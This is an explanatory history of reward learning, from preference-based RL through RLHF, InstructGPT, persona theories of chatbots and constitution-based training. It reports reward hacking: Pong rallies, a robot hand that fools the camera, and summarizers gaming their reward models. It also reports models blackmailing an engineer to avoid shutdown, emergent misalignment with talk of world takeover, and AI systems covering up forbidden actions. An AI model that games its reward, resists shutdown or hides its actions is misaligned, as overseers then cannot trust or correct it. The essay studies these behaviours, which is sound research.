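If the reward model learns from the early clips that losing a point is worth −1 but still assigns 0 to winning one, an agent that wins a game by 21 points to 15 earns −15. An agent that keeps the ball in play forever earns 0, the highest total available. Human error can't explain the failure in this test, because a program with access to the real score had answered every question. Leike and colleagues explained that once feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching situations that received no feedback. If the reward model overestimates their value, the agent learns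 to seek them out.

The remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons as training continues. Once long rallies appear in the clips, someone can compare them with winning a point, and that comparison can correct the reward model. Hibbard's 2004 revision relied on the same remedy, but he had no experiment to support it. The Pong result is evidence that a reward model can be accurate about the behaviour it was trained on and still be a poor thing to maximize.

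OpenAI's announcement described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to put itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The reward model had correctly learned what people would approve of, so more comparisons from the same camera would have confirmed what it had learned instead of correcting the behavior. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

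Both agents did well on a learned reward without doing what anyone wanted. In Pong, the reward model incorrectly predicted what its source of answers would prefer, while with the hand, people misjudged what had happened. Someone then had to notice that people had been fooled and find a better view, just as the designers of faulty hand-written rewards had to watch their agents and rewrite the code.

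### Scale and cost

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they took the basic approach from *APRIL* and its successor, and the short clips from Wilson and colleagues. They applied these ideas at a larger scale. Akrour's methods had worked with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a reward that was a simple weighted sum. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, the Atari agents learned from the images on the screen, and the reward models were neural networks. Unlike Wilson and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues used answers from real people and didn't need the clips to begin from the same situation.

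Short clips made it practical to collect many human comparisons. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but less than ten times as much human time. Contractors answered the average question in three to five seconds, so even the longest experiments needed about five hours of their work.

An Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 pairs of clips that people compared add up to about five hours of footage, roughly 0.5% of the agent's playing time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for the same run cost about $25. Paying someone that wage to watch all 926 hours would have cost about $6,700.

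The 2017 researchers concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further, since computing already cost nearly as much as the human labour. But Leike and colleagues wrote that several hundred to several thousand comparisons would still be too many for real-world problems. Giving the agent a better start is one way to need fewer. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a 2018 extension by Ibarz and others that first trained the agent on human demonstrations and then counted those demonstrations as better than anything the agent did itself.

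### Simple goals and complex values

The experiments showed that people can, with little effort, teach a machine a goal that is easy to judge but awkward to write down. At the end of their paper, the researchers also hoped for powerful systems that serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". OpenAI described removing the need for people to write goal functions as a step towards safe AI.

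The goals in the experiments were simple. The built-in rewards for the robot tasks were short formulas of positions and speeds, and Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler learner could have handled them. The 900 comparisons used to train the backflip supply at most 900 bits, about as much as 112 characters of text. That was enough to pick out a backflip for a robot with few moving parts, but by the counting argument it is far too little to describe what people value, unless the learner already has most of that information.

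People still wrote most of the goals, but in English instead of code. For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, contractors had instructions to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. This is a hand-written objective applied by a person. Such tests measure how well people can pass on a goal they have been given, but don't show what those people want.

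Contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. In a second or two, a person can see whether a robot is upright, but can't judge a decision whose effects appear much later unless they can predict those effects.

If two contractors disagree about who is doing better in Pong, at least one has probably made a mistake, so it makes sense to treat their disagreement as noise. But when people disagree about what is good, both may be reporting their values accurately. Lambert and colleagues ask whether later systems should treat such disagreement as noise or as information, and they list the idea that pairwise preferences can represent human values among the field's unexamined assumptions. The 2017 experiments could not test that idea because the researchers had chosen a single goal for each task in advance.

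## The 2018 reward modeling agenda and its use in language models

The comparison experiments of 2017 taught agents simple tasks in games and simulations. In November 2018, Jan Leike and five colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a plan for extending the method to tasks that have no score, such as answering emails, writing software or running a business.

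Under the plan, a reward model learns from a user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and a policy learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. The user judges only results, so the training algorithm has to determine which earlier actions produced them. Because the two parts are separate, engineers can swap in a more capable agent without teaching the goal again, and people can inspect the goal separately from the behaviour. If they understand the reward function, Leike's team wrote, "we know what the agent is optimizing for". This assumes that a trained policy pursues the reward it was trained on, which Turner later disputed.

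The team stated two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and machine learning systems had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples.

The second assumption is that, for many useful tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by reading through it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether "yes" is right can be as hard as answering the question. Leike's team argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce, but this helps only if people can recognize a bad explanation.

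*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) left out the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. It called these questions obviously important but limited the plan to one agent and one user. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, questioned this limit in the comments on a forum post announcing the plan, *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018). Dai wrote that people's judgement is reliable only in fairly familiar situations, and that a very capable agent might change a user's surroundings until the user's judgement was no longer reliable. Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the plan. Dai replied that the problem arises even with a single user, so it is hard to say what aligning an agent to that user means without addressing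 it.

### The existence argument

Leike's team hoped that one learned reward could deal with a class of problems, including agents that resist being switched off, cause damage as a side effect or cheat when nobody is watching. They argued that if there are any histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids these problems, then one can define a reward function that checks the history every few steps and gives a reward only if it is one of those histories. An agent that maximizes this reward would behave as intended.

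Suppose a cleaning robot can clean carefully, clean fast and break a vase, or cover its camera. Only the first history belongs to H, so it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The best policy is therefore to clean carefully. This reward function is easy to define because someone has already sorted the histories. For a real task, defining H would require the user's verdict on every possible course of events, a list that Yudkowsky thought nobody could write for the Outcome Pump.

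*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also acknowledges that the reward model might be unable to represent the right function, might need too much data to learn it, or might generalize wrongly from the data it has. It adds that even with the right function, training might produce a policy that behaves differently from what the function rewards.

The argument also gives no reason to prefer a learned reward. It does not depend on feedback, so it equally proves that a perfect hand-written reward function exists. The same construction would provide a reward function for breaking vases. The argument also requires a policy that is certain to stay within H, which is a stronger condition than H being non-empty. If the robot has a 1% chance of tripping and breaking the vase whatever it does, the vase survives in some histories, but no policy guarantees that it will. The argument does establish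 that a reward function can describe good behaviour if good behaviour is achievable, but the difficulty is finding that function.

### Recursive reward modeling

Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. The team's main example was an agent that writes fantasy novels. If a novel takes ten hours to read and the reward model needs 1,000 comparisons of two novels each, the reading alone would take 20,000 hours.

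They proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people first train assistants to help them judge the novels. One assistant might summarize the plot, while others check the grammar, follow how the characters develop or assess the flow of the prose. Each job is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the assistants by ordinary reward modeling. A person reads the assistants' reports and still makes the final judgement. If the reports on each novel take 15 minutes to read, the 1,000 comparisons take 500 hours. The trained novel-writing agent could then help people judge an agent with a harder task, and so on.

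The person has to divide up the judgement without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the plot comes from another book, the agent writing the novel may learn to copy. Leike's team suggested having one agent propose a division and another look for omissions. They left open whether errors build up from one level to the next. If each level preserved 95% of what mattered at the level before, ten levels would preserve about 60%.

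Rohin Shah raised two other doubts in the Alignment Newsletter. One was that some tasks take too long to produce a result that can be judged. Teaching mathematics to children, for example, could take months to produce one. Shah also disliked having to turn every goal into a reward function, because people find reward functions unintuitive. If an agent could understand instructions in ordinary language, Shah suspected it would be better not to translate them into a reward first.

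Dai asked whether the plan was part of Paul Christiano's research agenda, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. "I'm not entirely sure," Leike replied. His team had understood Christiano's idea, amplification, as training a machine to imitate how an expert reasons. To work out how many pineapples there are in Denmark, for example, such a machine would estimate how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops store them. If 6 million people each eat one a year and shops store each pineapple for a week, the answer is about 115,000. In recursive reward modeling, the assistants only help someone judge the finished answer, and nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning behind it.

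Christiano replied that he meant something more general. His framework, iterated amplification, alternates between two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, typically by splitting a task into pieces and calling on the agent for each one. Distillation then trains a new, faster agent on the result. Christiano wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this description, though he believed DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. He expected one of the two steps to contain nearly all the difficulty of alignment. The plans therefore differed mainly in what people had to do, and both would work only if people with trained helpers could supervise an agent more capable than the helpers.

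### Five challenges and the frozen reward models

Leike's team listed five obstacles to using reward modeling on harder tasks:

| Challenge | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Teaching the right reward takes more judgements than anyone can afford |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model gives poor ratings in unfamiliar situations |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model, or tampers with the system that computes the reward |
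| Unacceptable outcomes | A cooking robot learns not to use a poisonous ingredient only after using it |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but training produces a policy that does something else |

Leike et al. estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours in all, would cost roughly $50 million, which is expensive but possible. They were more worried about reward hacking, and said that uncertainty about whether better reward models could prevent it in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

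*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provided some evidence. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games using human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most answered by a program with access to the game score. In seven of the games, these agents beat agents trained only to imitate the demonstrations. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

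In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the frozen reward model, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, agents sometimes exploited the reward model temporarily, but new answers corrected it. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models. The published curves show one run per game, but they confirm on harder games the problem that the endless rallies in Pong had suggested a year earlier.

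Feedback from real people caused a different problem. Annotators tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour. Similar hints from people had helped an agent learn Enduro in 2017.

The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that an observer would infer from the policy's behaviour using perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model gives a robot 1 for being in the kitchen and 0 for being in the study. If the robot never tries the kitchen during training, it may settle in the study, and an observer would conclude that it prefers the study. Rewards that are too rare or training that stops too early can also cause a gap. Leike's team suggested that the reward model might have to compensate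 for such weaknesses in training instead of purely representing what the user wants.

This gap undermines the team's claim about knowing what an agent is optimizing for. Someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent was trained to optimize, but the agent may have learned to optimize something else. The gap is also hard to measure, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

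### From games to summaries

Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues at OpenAI soon applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). They started with a version of GPT-2, a model that had learned to continue text from the web. People read a passage from a book and chose the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was happy text, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

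A model that maximizes a learned reward without restraint can stop writing normal language. In one test, the output degenerated into repeated words. Ziegler and colleagues prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score r:

R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training would write the text, p_old is the probability that the original model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a summary, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. This shift improves the model's total score only if the reward model rates the summary highly enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty, called a KL penalty, also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model rates reliably.

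Summarizing proved harder. Trained on 60,000 human choices, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though they skipped greetings and other irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts, but they slightly preferred summaries from a program that just copied the first three sentences.

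The labellers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Copying did keep the summaries accurate in 26 of the 30 Reddit cases and 29 of the 30 news cases that the researchers examined. The reward model had learned what people rewarded, which was different from what the researchers wanted, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

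The researchers blamed poor data, which they attributed partly to updating the reward model throughout training, as the 2018 agenda recommended. A careless labeller's answers could shape the reward before anyone noticed the problem. For future work, the researchers planned to collect judgements in batches and keep the reward model frozen between batches.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and told them how they were doing. Labellers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43%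 for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The feedback-trained model's summaries were longer, which explains part of its advantage, but not most of it.

Stiennon and colleagues then weakened the KL penalty to test what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against a reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's ratings became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Optimizing for ROUGE, a hand-written formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text, also improved the summaries before making them worse, but the decline began sooner and the best summaries were not as good. On this task, the learned objective was a better target than the hand-written one.

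### InstructGPT

The next step was to train a model on whatever people asked of it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
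2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trained the model to score well on 31,000 prompts from customers.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned its own trainers' tastes. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks limited to the information supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

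The reward still had flaws. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

InstructGPT's task was also much easier than those of the agents in the 2018 agenda. In training, it wrote one answer, received one reward and moved on to a new prompt, so the training didn't test whether a learned reward would stay reliable while an agent ran a business for months.

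### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

RLHF became a standard part of building chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest systems. Developers still need people's preferences, Lambert explains, because nobody can write a precise formula for a good answer. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, use people's comparisons of answers without training a separate reward model.

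*DCRL* (2026) divides the rewards currently used to train models to reason into rules, such as running tests on a program, and learned reward models. Some of these reward models are themselves language models, including DeepSeek-GRM, which judges many kinds of answers. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey, calls reward models a cornerstone of alignment but criticizes those that give only an overall score, because people can't see what the score is based on.

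The survey describes growing interest in rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. A rubric for a medical question might add 5 points for advising urgent care, add 2 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and subtract 4 for inventing a dose. An answer that advises urgent care but invents a dose would score 1. The criteria are explicit, as in a hand-written reward, but applying them takes judgement.

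In *Rubricon* (2026), an AI system writes the rubrics and a separate model applies them. The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 1,204 health prompts and tested it on 500 others with expert-written rubrics. The model scored higher throughout training than one trained on rubrics from a rival method. But the same judge applied the rubrics in training and in the test, so a trained model could have raised its scores in both by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

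### How the agenda's predictions fared

One goal of the agenda was a method cheap enough for companies to use, and researchers achieved it. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

Leike's team had also speculated that agents would need less feedback if they had already learned broad human concepts. Results from language models fit this idea. When models were trained to write happy or vivid text, 20,000 human choices worked no better than 5,000. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though its feedback contained few examples of either. We would expect these results from the counting argument about value learning, since a few thousand labels can only select among concepts that a model already has.

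The first assumption, that machines can learn intentions accurately enough, held for the limited purpose of training a useful assistant. InstructGPT's reward models predicted labellers' choices about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for labellers whose choices they had not been trained on. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But the summarizing experiment showed that a reward model accurate enough for mild optimization can be badly misleading under strong optimization, so the accuracy needed depends on how strong the optimization is.

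The evidence is mixed on the agenda's second assumption, that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. As the agenda expected, people could recognize summaries that were better than human-written ones. But the "smart copiers", earlier models that summarized mostly by copying sentences from the source text, succeeded because labellers were judging something easier than quality. And InstructGPT was first trained on human demonstrations, so it didn't rely on human judgement alone.

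Hiring people to supply preferences forced researchers to consider whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its contractors, who were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, as well as those of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions and the customers who supplied prompts. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues also considered it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences.

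Recursive reward modeling has not become standard practice. InstructGPT's labellers judged answers without AI assistants trained to help them, and in 2022 its developers still described recursive methods as proposals for future systems. The nearest example they gave was a project on summarizing whole books, where people find it hard to evaluate the summaries directly. AI systems now do much more of the judging, but the judge in *Rubricon* scores each answer in place of a person, while the assistants in the 2018 plan were meant to help a person decide.

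## Imitation of human text as a source of goals and values

Before OpenAI trained its language models on human preferences, they had already learned to write by continuing text from the web, a stage that researchers call pretraining. In their plans of 2011 to 2018, alignment researchers mostly didn't foresee how much this stage would supply. Models learned concepts like fairness and revenge, and a large stock of human-like characters, by predicting ordinary text that nobody had gathered to teach values. The grasp of human values that Barnett pointed to in GPT-4 comes largely from pretraining.

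A few researchers had come close to this idea. Russell had hoped to use writing and film as evidence for a reward function, Christiano's 2012 procedure relied on a predictive model of one person's brain, and Taylor and colleagues had listed imitating people as a research topic. The proposals for imitation involved copying a suitable person doing a suitable task, whereas a model trained on the web learns to imitate whoever wrote each page, including liars, teenagers and thriller writers.

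### Predicting the next word

A language model takes the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows.

Suppose stories often contain a scene in which someone tells an AI they are about to switch it off. The AI accepts this in 70% of these scenes and resists in 30%. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that puts 99% on acceptance has a higher average penalty, 1.39, because it is penalized heavily whenever the AI in the story resists. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the mixture, whereas an agent that wanted the AI to accept would choose acceptance every time.

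Learning to predict text gives a model no single objective to pursue, so a pretrained language model resembles AIXI's predictor without its planner. The training objective is to minimize a penalty that depends only on how well the model's probabilities match the text, not on what happens in it. The best prediction for a beginner's chess game includes a beginner's blunders, and the same network can continue a speech for a policy and then a speech against it. During pretraining, the model's guesses also don't affect the text it sees next, so it gets no practice at steering events.

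Calling this imitation is slightly misleading, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a reader would have to factor it, which is far harder. So the writers' skill doesn't limit how much skill training can require of the model.

### A stock of characters

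Knowing what someone believes and wants helps predict what they will write next. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas argued that language models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people mentioned in it. Andreas also described where models fell short, noting that they learn without the social and physical surroundings that help children connect words with what a speaker is thinking.

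For example, four years later, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model, one with no training as an assistant, the start of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that David has wanted the same job for years. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference, which reflects what Linda and David each want and what Linda doesn't know.

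Inverse reinforcement learning needs a theory of human error, and researchers had been writing these theories by hand. Human text is also full of them. A novelist may write that a man lights a cigarette and despises himself for it, and the reader learns that the act doesn't reveal what he wants on reflection. But text also contains many bad theories, and learning to predict text isn't enough to pick out the good ones.

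Some researchers call a language model a simulator, to separate the network that produces the text from the characters who appear in it. Earlier writers had usually treated the trained policy and the agent as the same thing, so they could ask what goal the policy had. With a simulator, the answer depends on which character is speaking. A scene can contain several characters with opposed aims, and they may all disappear when the scene changes.

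Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied this idea to chatbots. They say the idea is not new and list Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), among those who had already discussed it. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", which refines the model's representation of the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely explain the chatbot's behavior.

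Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from odd behaviour that training had no obvious reason to reward. Asked why people crave sugar, Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping just before the name of a secret goal, and the model filled in paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in its later training encouraged that goal. By the 2020s, an obsession with paperclips, taken from Bostrom's thought experiment, was a stock trait of fictional AIs that a model could imitate.

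Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in this activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions of these models, so training as an assistant did not create it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a bias in this evidence. Researchers may find more patterns left over from pretraining because those patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones.

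### Insecure code and its side effects

If a model learns from training what sort of character the Assistant is, training on a narrow task could change its behavior broadly. Betley and others found such a case in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained several models on examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved badly in reply to general questions unrelated to programming. Some talked of harming people or taking over the world. The effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

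The persona account explains both results by what the code implies about its writer. Suppose that, before this training, the model treats the Assistant as 98% likely to be a conscientious programmer and 2% likely to be a saboteur. A conscientious programmer adds an unrequested flaw 1% of the time, and a saboteur does so half the time. Out of 10,000 possible Assistants, 98 conscientious programmers and 100 saboteurs would have written the first example, so the chance of a saboteur rises from 2% to about 51%. Saboteurs in books and on forums also tend to say other unpleasant things, so the model becomes more likely to say them too. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, nearly everyone would have supplied it, and the chance of a saboteur would have stayed near 2%.

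Researchers have used this to develop a remedy called inoculation prompting. They keep the bad examples but change the request so that the user asks for the bad behaviour, and the broad misalignment goes away. The same reasoning applies to a stranger case. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began stating that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

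A real network doesn't do this arithmetic, and Marks and colleagues think experiments don't fully support the view that training works just like updating on evidence. But Wang and others found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that researchers can turn up or down to strengthen or suppress emergent misalignment. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic has found similar patterns for other traits, which it calls persona vectors. It describes its attempts to shape a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

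### What models read about AI

An assistant learns early in its training that it is an AI, and many of the AIs described in its training text are villains. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this matters by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

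The researchers then posed 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some dilemmas came from articles and similar material, and the invented documents described situations like these. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| What the model read | Bad choices, article dilemmas | Bad choices, textbook dilemmas |
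|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook dilemmas. The harm from bad examples is much less certain. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. On the textbook dilemmas, the extra bad examples made no difference. Removing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

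All four models then had the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs still did better than the model that had read ordinary text, choosing badly on 9% of the article dilemmas against 34%. The model that had read extra stories of bad AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, contrary to what a simple theory of bad role models would predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

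Developers could use this without retraining from scratch. When the good documents were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished assistant made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. The experiment is limited because the models were small, each version was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The good documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

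### Written principles

Meanwhile, people had gone back to writing down what they wanted, in English. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method that starts from a short list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The model is then trained to give the rewritten answer directly. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human judgements of harmfulness in training the reward model used for reinforcement learning.

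Asimov's laws were also a short list in English, and Hibbard objected in 2001 that applying such laws takes judgement. No program could supply that judgement then. A system can follow a principle like "choose the less harmful answer" only if it already has a serviceable idea of harm, which pretraining provides. People write the principles, but the model's interpretation of words like "harmful" determines what they mean in each case.

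Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is much longer and gives reasons for the conduct it asks for. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character. Fiction offers few examples of a mind that is comfortable being switched off or can work alongside many copies of itself, so a developer who wants those traits may have to describe them. The document is then both a text for the model to read and a standard for judging its answers. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that teaching models the content of their written specification improves how later alignment training generalizes.

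In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used the constitution to correct a fault found in 2025, when Anthropic placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, produced it as a side effect of teaching other skills, or failed to cover such situations, and concluded that the last was mostly to blame. Claude 4's training for good conduct had consisted mainly of conversations, while these tests asked the model to act on its own with software tools. With little relevant training, it treated the scene as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

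The obvious repair was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. This helped surprisingly little:

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
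| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the examples behind the last row, a user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant talks it through with them. Claude wrote these answers, then rewrote each one using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. So nearly all the benefit came from a model interpreting a written document, without a person spelling out each case. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

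Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on documents that described the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs of good character. In these experiments, which began from a pretrained model, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't designed to reduce blackmail, and many were about ordinary awkward conversations. In a further experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

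This is good evidence that explanations can carry over to situations unlike those in training. But it comes from one company's tests of its own models, and three kinds of fictional dilemma can't represent everything that might go wrong. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

### Character and values

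Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

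The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test dilemmas brought its blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. But Lindsey's observation is hard to explain with the simplest version of the persona account, which Lindsey helped to write. If every training example were evidence about one Assistant, the effects of good examples should spread as widely as those of the insecure code. One possible explanation is that a model can play somewhat different characters in different settings, so what it learns in conversation may not change how it behaves when operating software. The effect of changing the AI's name fits this explanation.

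A deeper objection is that a network could play a character without having its values, as an actor can play a saint without being one. Marks and colleagues compare several views of what might underlie the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. At the other, the network is more like an operating system, which runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. For instance, if training rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might switch to whichever character held their attention, though none of those characters cared about engagement.

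If the network has no goals of its own, making the character good makes the system good, apart from mistakes. But if something else is choosing which character to play, the character's good behaviour is evidence only about the character, and training on more stories about kind AIs might only make the system better at playing a kind one.

The experiments so far don't settle whether models have steady goals of their own. When asked to continue text outside a conversation, assistants usually write much as a purely pretrained model would, which is evidence against such goals. But Marks and colleagues found an exception when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between an ordinary probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. It gave an 88%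 chance to the side of the coin that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. In many variations of this test, the pretrained version of the model usually gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the model's predictions even when it was writing as the user.

Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on the constitution, a model's answers about what Claude thinks differed from its answers about what "you" think, and that this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take this to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character. The gap doesn't prove that the model has some other set of values, since it may have learned facts about Claude without applying them to itself. Either way, a system that knows a description of good values won't necessarily act on them.

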